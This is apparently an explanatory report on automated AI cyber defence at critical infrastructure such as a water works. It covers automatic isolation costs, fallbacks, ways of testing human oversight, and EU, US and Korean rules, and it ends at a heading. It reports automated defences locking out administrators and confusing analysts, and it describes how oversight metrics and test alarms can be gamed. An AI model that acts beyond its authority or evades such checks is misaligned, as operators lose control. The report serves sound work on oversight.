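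If Microsoft's 99% figure held for the controller in the example, automation would be the better choice there too. Waiting would cost about $198,000 on average, compared with $20,000 for mistaken isolations, and any precision above about 91% would be enough to favour automation. But Microsoft's figure comes from office computers, accounts and email, and Microsoft currently supports automatic isolation only for workstations. The figure is also an average across all its customers, and the rate at any one of them may be far from it. For example, a utility with one real attack and one mistaken containment a year has a precision of 50%. Ndichu and colleagues found that few studies test AI in working SOCs, so there is little independent evidence to compare with Microsoft's figure.

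An automated response can cause trouble even when it is right. CSO Online reports a case from Enriquez's paper in which an employee typed a password into a fake website in spring 2025. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise their own software had done this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership.

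For OT, the nearest equivalent is still an experiment. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained on an imitation industrial network with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network traffic and estimates how far an intruder has got. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory computer or one tank process, or reset all the computers and controllers at once. A reset restarts the target and gives it new credentials and a new network address, but it can interrupt the process.

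The best version performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the true state of the network, but it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real utility wouldn't have. The researchers collected 40,000 measurements over 14 days and estimated that a full model of the traffic would need about 100 million, which would take 95 years at the same pace. They did not test other networks or other kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for later work. Until someone has done that work, the experiment doesn't justify an owner letting such an agent restart a real pump.

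The agent's running estimate of the intruder's progress could be useful sooner than its automated resets. Pogorelec points out that a console could show staff the probability that an attacker has taken over each machine, without resetting any of them automatically. Operators would have better evidence and would still make the decision.

### Safe fallbacks

Even a good automated defence will sometimes act wrongly or stop working, so its owner has to plan for both. One safeguard is a time limit. Microsoft's device isolation ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, and staff can end it sooner. This limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, but an infected machine may return to the network if nobody has cleaned it. The period should therefore be longer than the staff's slowest realistic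 response. At a utility with no night shift, a one-hour limit could reconnect an infected machine before staff arrive in the morning.

Staff also need a quick way to reverse the action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that Defender users can select the affected account or device and release it. The incident page labels whatever the software has contained, which should help analysts avoid the confusion of 2025. But staff can't reverse the action if the software has locked out everyone with permission to do so, as happened to the administrator in Enriquez's test. Enriquez calls for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges. One possibility is an emergency administrator account that the automation can't disable, with its password kept offline. The automation couldn't contain an intruder who obtained that account, which is a reason to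 have only one or two. Microsoft allows such exclusions but advises against them because they weaken protection.

For a physical process, ending the automated action may not be enough. A controller isolated from the network can keep running its local program, which is dangerous if the intruder has already changed it. The water works needs a fallback that it can maintain without the AI system or the suspect controller, such as manual dosing with hand-tested samples, and someone on site who knows how to do it. The plant's conventional safety limits should also work independently of the AI, so that an AI failure does not remove both protections.

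An automated defence should warn the operator when it needs a person to take over. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, requires automated systems to keep users informed of their current mode and to report when they fail or deteriorate. Without such a report, an operator may assume that a failed detector has found no threats. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a power-grid agent, proposed by Marot and colleagues, that alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. This gives the operator time to understand the state of the grid before taking over.

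An owner can often avoid choosing between immediate isolation and a ten-minute wait by automating a smaller step. At the water works, the software could cut off remote access at once and leave the controller running until the operator has checked it. If an hour without remote access costs $2,000, the expected cost of a mistaken cut in the 30% example is $1,400, compared with $60,000 for waiting. This works only while the intruder depends on the remote connection. If the intruder has already reprogrammed the controller, cutting remote access won't stop the harm, and the operator still has to decide about the pump.

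## How can an organisation tell whether its human oversight works?

Having a person approve automated actions protects a waterworks only if that person would notice a wrong action. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that people often can't notice such errors. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress human discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input.

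Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies require. They follow an algorithm's incorrect advice and override its correct advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. In one of Green's examples, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Second, requiring oversight can make a poor system look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm it wouldn't trust to decide alone and cite the employee who checks it as a safeguard.

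Green's remedy is "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it. Developers would test whether people can do so in a laboratory, first with lay people and then with the practitioners who will use the system. The public or an elected body would review the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. If a system needs frequent overrides to be safe, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it.

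### How far the critique applies to infrastructure

Other writers accept much of Green's evidence but are more hopeful about oversight. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece, cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It proposes randomised trials for each high-risk use, a remedy similar to Green's. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard, despite problematic assumptions about human judgement.

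*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes slower kinds of oversight, such as a developer watching for declining accuracy over weeks. Green's critique covers only human judgement at the moment of each decision, so it applies directly to an analyst who clicks "approve" but less to an engineer who reviews a month of closed alarms.

General-purpose AI may make the problem worse. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that a reviewer can find an error in an AI's analysis only if they already know the right analysis or work it out themselves, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. This is only partly true at a utility, because an operator can test a water sample without redoing the AI's analysis, but it does apply to an analyst who has only the AI's summary.

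Green's evidence also comes largely from courts, policing and welfare, where people may disagree about the right decision. Whether an alarm came from an attack is a matter of fact, so an infrastructure owner can at least test oversight on alarms whose cause is known.

The European Data Protection Supervisor offers EU institutions a self-assessment checklist for overseeing automated decisions (EDPS, 2026). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of human oversight. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, while a test can establish whether staff notice a wrong output and press the button in time. Tests are more expensive, need people who know how to run experiments, and may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff.

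### Test alarms mixed into real work

An owner can mix artificial alarms into the normal queue and record what staff do with them. The best-documented precedent is airport baggage screening. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The method measures how often screeners detect threats and counters the low-prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss rare targets.

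In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more artificial threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the artificial images had odds of passing a covert test that were almost 50% higher.

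The scores still overstated screeners' performance, because screeners found a larger share of the artificial items than the 79% they found in the covert tests. Their scores also rose over the four years, either because they became better at the job or because they had seen the same images before. Some images look fake, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the method. In the United Kingdom, the contractor QinetiQ supplies the threat items and checks the finished images on the regulator's behalf, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

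Measuring one screener reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication, but for decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests in six months.

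In a SOC, 100 tests per analyst in six months is about four a week, few compared with the thousands of other alarms, but that could be too many in a control room. The example plant from earlier has about 526 false alarms and 0.9 real ones a year. Four tests a week would add about 200 alarms a year that look like attacks, so a convincing alarm would be a test more than 99% of the time. Operators might then treat a real attack as another test. A few tests a year, scored for the whole shift, would be safer, although they would reveal little about any one operator.

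Alarms are also harder to fake than X-ray images. A screener sees most of the evidence on one screen, whereas an analyst who investigates a fake chlorine alarm will look for a matching login and may phone the plant, so engineers would have to plant matching records. The software should reveal the test as soon as the analyst escalates the alarm, before anyone touches a pump. Engineers should insert the alarm before the filter, so that they test whether the software suppresses it as well as what the analyst decides. They should keep the list of tests off the systems the SOC monitors, because an intruder who found it could disguise an attack as a test.

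The tests should also include harmless alarms. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have received a perfect score.

Airports are critical infrastructure, but finding a knife in a bag is a different task from recognising a cyberattack. No utility appears to have published results from test alarms in its control room or security operations centre.

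### Wrong recommendations in exercises

Test alarms show whether people notice attacks, but not whether they would overrule the AI. An owner can test this with an exercise in which the AI gives some wrong recommendations. A control group that works without the AI's verdicts, as in Bono's phishing trial, lets the owner separate mistakes caused by the AI's influence from those caused by difficult cases.

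*Human review*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), similarly lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. For security decisions, this test is safer on a training copy of the queue than on the live one, where a false "harmless" label could hide a real attack.

Most of the recommendations should be right, as in normal work, and the owner should also count how often staff wrongly reject the right ones. Small exercises give only rough estimates. If staff reject 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88% at 95% confidence. An exercise of that size can reveal a serious problem, but it can't reliably show which of two similar screens works better.

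Staff's own views of how well they did are not a reliable test of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident even as they missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault.

### Reviewing alarms that the system closed

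The owner can estimate how many real attacks the system has already dismissed by having someone investigate a random sample of closed alarms, including those the filter suppressed. Test alarms and exercises do not provide this estimate.

Suppose a SOC's software closes 100,000 alarms a year, and a reviewer investigates 300 of them and finds no missed attacks. If 1% of the closed alarms were attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which allows up to about 1,000 missed attacks a year. Dividing 3 by the number of alarms reviewed gives a quick estimate of this upper limit on the rate.

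Even ten real attacks closed by the system could be disastrous, and a sample of 300 alarms would include none of them about 97% of the time. To bring the limit down to ten missed attacks, the SOC would have to review about 26,000 alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would occupy nearly four full-time analysts for a year.

The owner can make the same review effort more useful by sampling more heavily where a missed attack would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the closed alarms involve access to pump controllers and the other 98,000 involve office systems. The table shows two ways to choose 300 alarms and, at 95% confidence, the most attacks the system could still have missed if the reviewer finds none.

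| How the SOC chooses the sample | Controller alarms reviewed | Possible missed attacks on controllers | Office alarms reviewed | Possible missed attacks on office systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all closed alarms | 6 | About 790 | 294 | About 990 |
| Mostly from controller alarms | 200 | About 30 | 100 | About 2,900 |

The second plan gives a much better check on the pumps and a worse one on office computers. Some office alarms should stay in the sample because intruders often reach a plant through the business network. Reviewing all 2,000 controller alarms would take about 500 hours, which a large utility might consider worthwhile.

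This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer recognises every attack. Bono's control group recognised only 83% of the attacks that the AI had called safe. At that rate, the limit for 300 alarms rises from about 1% to 1.2%. The owner can measure the reviewers' accuracy by adding a few known attacks to the sample. Reviewers should not see the original verdict. In Siddique's theory of AI-assisted safety analysis, people who work independently of the AI avoid adopting its framing, and they avoid doubting findings that the AI did not make.

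Even a perfect review covers only attacks that raised an alarm, so it cannot reveal those that the detector missed altogether.

### What approval rates and decision times show

Approval rates are easy to collect because the software already records each click, but they are also easy to misread because good and bad oversight can produce the same rate. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 980 of them right, and staff approve 985, a rate of 98.5%. They may have rejected 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, which would be good oversight, or they may have rejected 15 right ones and approved every mistake.

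A high approval rate can show that staff are missing errors if the owner knows from independent reviews how often the system is wrong. If staff had approved 995 of these recommendations, at least 15 of the approvals would have been mistakes, because only 980 were right. If they had approved all 1,000, they would have caught none of the 20 errors. Without an estimate of the system's accuracy, even 100% approval could mean that there was nothing to reject.

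Decision times also give some evidence of whether oversight works. If the evidence for an alert takes at least 30 seconds to read and an analyst routinely approves in three, the analyst isn't reading it. That may be fine for a nightly backup they recognise, but not for an unfamiliar login to a controller. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the analyst read the material, since they may have been doing something else. Organisations can learn more by checking whether analysts slow down for unusual cases and whether they open the logs. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a similar check, in which organisations flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

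Owners should calculate these figures separately for each kind of verdict, because an average can hide poor review of one kind. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, where a manager weighs up the successful candidate's application but may reject another with one click because of a low automated score. A SOC could have the same problem if analysts investigate "malicious" verdicts carefully but accept "harmless" ones with little scrutiny.

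All of these measures become less reliable when managers set targets for them. Staff can reject a few recommendations at random to lower their approval rate, or wait before clicking to lengthen their decision times. They can escalate everything to catch every test alarm, or warn colleagues which alarms are tests. Targets for the number of alarms closed do more direct harm. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The share of planted errors that staff catch is harder to fake if the owner also counts wrongly rejected recommendations and someone outside the team chooses the cases.

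### Drills without the AI

Gaube and colleagues count taking over from a failed AI system as a form of effective oversight. This ability needs its own test. In a SOC, analysts could work for a few hours without the AI's rankings and summaries while a colleague outside the exercise watches the AI's output for real attacks. In a control room, operators could run a simulated plant by hand. Repeating these drills every six months would show whether people are losing skills they no longer practise.

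The AI should sometimes fail silently in these drills. An announced shutdown tests only whether people can do the work without it. If a detector stops updating while its screen still looks normal, the drill also tests how long people take to notice. The owner should also measure how much warning people need to take over. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018 alerted its operator just 0.2 seconds before the collision, after driving itself for nearly 20 minutes.

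The study of the simulated formaldehyde plant shows one way to measure the results. Amazu and colleagues compared four groups with increasing levels of support, from none to an AI system that helped with decisions. The researchers used the simulator's logs, rather than participants' memories, to measure reaction times and identify which screens participants opened and which alarms they silenced.

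Real plants already store records of manual interventions, but Amazu and colleagues note that companies rarely analyse them. The data may also be hard to use, as an earlier analysis at a gas producer found. Before the first drill, an owner should therefore check that it can answer these questions from its logs. No infrastructure owner appears to have published repeated results from drills without AI, so there is no field evidence on how quickly these skills fade or how often staff need to practise them.

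## What do laws and official guidance require of human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI, but they do not yet apply to critical infrastructure. When they do, they will probably not cover most software that only detects cyberattacks. US rules for electricity, nuclear plants and pipelines are already binding and require monitoring, but they were not designed around AI. The most specific advice on AI in OT comes from CISA and its partner agencies, and it is voluntary for infrastructure owners.

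### The AI Act's rules on oversight

The AI Act divides the duties for "high-risk" systems mainly between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The deployer would usually be the infrastructure owner.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

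- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty on automation bias is fairly weak. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that overseers resist it. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial knew how often the AI was right, but its wrong "safe" verdicts still misled many of them. Green criticised this kind of gap in oversight policies.

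Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most such cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, a human on the loop can be enough. The water works could let software isolate a controller at once, provided an operator could reverse the isolation and stop the software safely. A safe stop takes more planning if the software regulates pressure in the mains, because something else then has to take over.

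Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed could endanger health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

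Article 26's requirement of authority could matter most at night. An analyst who can see that the software is wrong but has to wake a manager before overriding it arguably lacks that authority.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26. These are the current dates:

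| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

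In December 2026, therefore, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds anyone yet.

The exemption for existing systems is broad because it covers a whole type and model. If a supplier sells the first unit of a pressure monitor model in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the high-risk rules. An owner who buys one in 2030 could get a product that was not designed to meet Article 14. The deadline for public authorities closes part of this gap, but it may be unclear whether a city's water company counts as a public authority.

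The European Union's AI literacy duty already applies to all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

Annex III covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, heating, gas or water. AI built into rail or aviation equipment can count as high-risk under separate product laws.

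The July 2026 amendments redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Recital 55, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. This follows the usual distinction between security and safety, which is hard to maintain in OT. If an intrusion detector misses someone who raises the chlorine dose at a water works, its failure helps to endanger the customers. Counting only direct causes of harm would justify the exclusion, because the detector only fails to stop the intruder, but that test could also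 exclude fire alarms, which the recital treats as safety components.

Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The amended definition contains no exception for cybersecurity, so the exclusion has less legal force than the definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, offer guidance on these questions. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still presented them as a draft in September, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted them since. The draft also predates the new definition, so the final version may differ.

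The draft adds a condition that could exclude many small utilities. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), AI falls under the infrastructure category only if the government has designated its deployer a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) similarly links the category to the services of designated entities. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. The deployer doesn't have to tell a supplier about its designation and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules when it invites bids.

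### Three cases at the water works

Suppose a designated water works buys a network intrusion detector that flags odd logins and alerts analysts in the SOC. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page places similar software for the electricity grid outside the high-risk category. That software serves only cybersecurity, alerts security staff, and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. On this reading, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the water works' detector, even if it suppressed thousands of alarms before anyone saw them. Cybersecurity law, such as the EU's NIS2 directive, could still apply.

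The European Commission lists AI systems used as water-pressure sensors as high-risk, and recital 55 also gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. If such a system wrongly reports normal pressure, operators may not notice dirty groundwater seeping into the mains. Unless the exemption for existing models applied, the provider would have to design the system for human oversight, and the water works would have to appoint competent people to oversee it.

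The chlorine detector is harder to classify, because the Commission's examples for similar systems conflict:

| System | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns | High-risk |
| AI that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk |
| AI that warns a grid control centre of possible outages, as one precaution among several | Not high-risk |
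| Patrol robots at heating plants that can detect problems but not intervene | Not high-risk |

A pressure sensor can't intervene either, so the reason for excluding the robots would seem to exclude it too. The best way to reconcile the examples may be to ask how much safety depends on the system. The AI detector at the water works is probably high-risk if operators have nothing else to warn them of an overdose, but probably not if a separate device stops the dosing pump at a fixed chlorine limit, because the detector is then an extra precaution.

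Human checking is a poor reason to leave a system out of the high-risk category, because the owner would then have no duty to appoint a competent person to do that checking. Such an exclusion also fits badly with the draft's general approach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category under the draft.

The third product combines both functions. It compares logins with chlorine and pressure readings, and can isolate a controller that an intruder seems to have taken over. Its purpose is not solely cybersecurity, so recital 55 does not clearly exclude it from being a safety component. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can qualify as a safety component either by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. The product qualifies by purpose if the provider sells it to prevent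 chlorine overdoses. Even if the provider describes it only as a security product, it may qualify because isolating a controller by mistake could cut the pressure in the mains.

The provider could try to avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the product into a security module and a process-monitoring module. The split would be more convincing if the security module only raised alarms. If it can also isolate controllers, its malfunction could still endanger people. Until the Court of Justice rules on such a case, the cautious choice is to treat the combined product as high-risk.

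An owner can also turn an ordinary security product into a high-risk one. If the water works connects an alarm-only detector to the dosing pump's shut-off, it may have changed the product's intended purpose. If so, the water works would take on the provider's duties under Article 25, including those in Article 14. The original supplier would have to share technical documentation and known limitations, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives security suppliers a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

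### The joint guidance of December 2025

The guidance from CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies covers AI in operational technology (OT), whether or not it would count as high-risk under the AI Act. The guidance creates no legal duties, and its disclaimer describes every action under it as voluntary. Several companies that sell OT security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to it.

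The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can review them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, the agencies suggest having a person step in based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. At the water works, for example, the AI might adjust the chlorine dose within a narrow range but need an operator's approval if a second sensor disagreed. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

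This caution is in tension with CISA's November 2026 call for faster containment and advance authorisation. An owner can follow both by authorising the software to lock accounts or cut remote access, while keeping people in charge of pumps and controllers.

The agencies want owners to know how many false alarms to expect and how that number compares with the base rate of real events, but they set no acceptable ratio. The example plant from earlier could follow this advice perfectly and still have a detector whose alarms are almost all false. The guidance also gives sample requirements for an AI maintenance tool, including that false alarms should be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

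Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs, with their times, so that investigators can reconstruct its decisions. The AI should also have an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. A separate identity would have helped the analysts who mistook their own security software's actions for an intruder's.

The agencies recommend that owners decide in advance how badly the AI can perform before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. The incident response plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also recommend contracts that let the owner switch off AI features and require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

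The advice on explanations is less settled. The agencies encourage operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, and owners to explore tools that make those decisions easier to understand. But they concede that such tools are designed to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether they would be adequate for OT. In the tests on recorded attacks, the component ranked first was usually the wrong one, which supports that doubt. A more dependable part of the advice is to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor, or what they can see and hear at the machine.

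### US rules for electricity, nuclear plants and pipelines

US sector regulators can impose binding duties, but their main security rules in force in 2025 did not require a person to approve an automated response to a cyberattack. One nuclear rule could in effect require such approval for equipment that influences a reactor.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding in the United States. One standard, CIP-007, requires owners of important grid systems to log security events and generate alerts, including an alert when the logging itself fails. For the systems with the highest potential impact, the owner must review a summary or sample of the logged events at least every 15 days to look for undetected attacks. This resembles a review of closed alarms, but the standard leaves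 the size of the sample to the owner.

A newer standard, CIP-015, requires owners to detect unusual activity inside their networks and evaluate it to decide what to do. The federal regulator approved it in June 2025, and the first compliance deadlines are in 2028. Owners can choose their methods, so the standard neither requires AI nor requires a person to do the evaluation.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to be able to detect, respond to and recover from cyberattacks. Its rules on reactor operation come closer to requiring human approval. In general, only licensed operators may work the reactor's controls. Nobody may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Regulators wrote this rule for people rather than software, but a plant would struggle to justify an AI defence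 that stopped such equipment without the operator's consent. The rule would not apply to an AI locking an office account.

Nuclear rules also require the reactor's protection system to act automatically when conditions approach set limits, because waiting for a person could be too slow. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations by November 2026, so owners need to check the current wording of all these provisions.

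The Transportation Security Administration, one of two relevant regulators for pipelines, requires owners of critical pipelines to monitor continuously for threats and to be able to isolate their industrial control systems when an attack on the office network puts those systems at risk. Its directives mention software that automates incident response as one way to meet its requirements, so they are more open to automation than the joint guidance.

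The federal pipeline safety agency's control-room rules deal more directly with people. Owners must define the authority and responsibilities of control-room staff. They must also identify, every month, safety-related data points that produced false alarms or had their alarms inhibited, and test, every year, the communication plan that staff would need to operate the pipeline by hand. These rules address safety rather than cyberattacks, but an owner could extend the same routines to an AI detector with little extra work.

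US water utilities have fewer duties of this kind. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess the resilience of their computer systems and their monitoring practices, but it does not specify who must respond to an alarm.

### South Korea's rule on human supervision

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human oversight more directly. It lists energy supply, drinking-water production and nuclear facilities among the areas where AI can be "high-impact", meaning it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Businesses that supply such AI or services based on it must provide for human management and supervision, manage the risks and keep records of what they have done.

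This definition does not depend on whether the AI is a safety component, so it might cover some security software that the EU's draft guidelines leave out, especially software that can interrupt the water supply. The Act itself does not specify what adequate supervision consists of.

### What the rules leave undefined

Article 26 requires "necessary" competence but names no qualification, test or amount of experience. An owner could appoint someone who had attended a half-day course and argue that this was enough. US rules for reactor operators are more precise. An operator has to pass a written examination and an operating test to get a licence, and then requalify regularly. No comparable licence exists for the analyst who oversees a reactor's intrusion detector.

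Article 14 also sets no response time. It requires a way to stop the system, but the person who can stop it might be asleep. US rules for many newer gas pipelines do set a limit, requiring the owner to close the relevant valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. A single limit would be harder to set for cyberattacks, since a chlorine overdose may take hours to reach customers while ransomware can spread in minutes. An owner could still set a different limit for each process.

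The AI Act, the joint guidance and the US security rules also set no limit on how many systems or alarms one person may oversee. Even a fully trained analyst with every necessary power would have less than 15 seconds per alarm if they had to review 2,000 in a shift. It is also unclear whether overseers of a high-risk system must be able to see the alarms it suppressed, or only those it showed them.

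None of these texts requires an owner to measure how many of the AI's mistakes its staff catch. A provider can comply with Article 14 by giving overseers the means to notice and correct errors, even if they rarely do so.

Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps in the EU. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development. The European Union also expects the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26.

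Owners don't have to wait for either. The water works could require that someone with the authority to stop the dosing pump answer a call within ten minutes at any hour, then test this with an unannounced call at three in the morning.

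## Who is accountable when an automated decision is wrong?

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When an automated security decision cuts off the water, the infrastructure owner normally has to explain it first, because customers and regulators deal with the owner, not its suppliers. Whether the owner can recover its losses from a supplier depends mostly on their contract. Whether it is fair to blame an individual is a separate question, which depends on what that person knew and could control.

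### Three errors and who could have prevented them

An AI system at the water works might dismiss a real attack, or isolate a healthy controller and stop the supply. A security vendor might also send out a faulty update that crashes the computers it should protect, a failure that involves no judgement about an attack. The table shows what each party could typically have known or controlled beforehand.

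| | Missed attack | Needless shutdown | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or operator | Could check the evidence, if the software showed them the alarm | Could refuse or reverse the action, given time and authority | Little before the crash, but could help with recovery |
| Infrastructure owner | Chose the detector, the filter settings and the staffing | Chose which actions need approval and what fallback to maintain | Could delay updates if the product allowed it, and rehearse recovery |
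| The owner's managers | Approved the budget and the level of risk | Approved the software's authority to act | Could ask what would happen if one vendor's product failed everywhere |
| Vendor | Knew the test results and known blind spots | Set the default thresholds and built the means of reversal | Wrote, tested and released the update |
| Outside SOC provider | Decided how many analysts watched how many clients | Could ask the control room before isolating anything | Might manage the client's update settings |

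An analyst cannot catch an attack if the filter suppressed the alarm, or stop an update that installs itself overnight. The owner and the vendor have some control over all three errors.

Outside SOC providers watch the alarms of several clients at once, and their analysts may never have visited the plant. Such providers are common, and ten of the 25 practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worked for one. The vendor may know how often its product makes mistakes across thousands of networks, but not what a particular controller does. The operator knows that, but has never seen the error rate. After an accident, the provider, the vendor and the operator can each truthfully say that they lacked vital information.

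### Can learning software leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour, and an operator who follows the manual takes over responsibility for using it. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

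A chlorine detector, for example, might learn to treat a slow overdose as normal, even though no engineer wrote that rule and the supplier never saw the data it learned from.

One objection is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular accident. An owner who connects a detector to a pump knows the detector will sometimes be wrong, even if nobody can say when. Connecting it is an ordinary human decision, and so is leaving the plant without a fallback. Many detectors also don't learn in use, because the supplier keeps the model unchanged between updates. They may still be hard to predict, but the supplier can test the exact version that customers run.

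The law can also make a manufacturer pay without proof that anyone was careless. This compensates victims but doesn't settle who deserves blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from the ability to explain a decision, from answering to the public, and from the duty to prevent future harm. At a utility, the lack of an explanation may be the more pressing problem, since one expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had done.

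The responsibility gap is therefore probably narrower in critical infrastructure than Matthias suggested. It remains where the owner had sensibly limited the system's authority and no reasonable test would have revealed the error.

### The moral crumple zone

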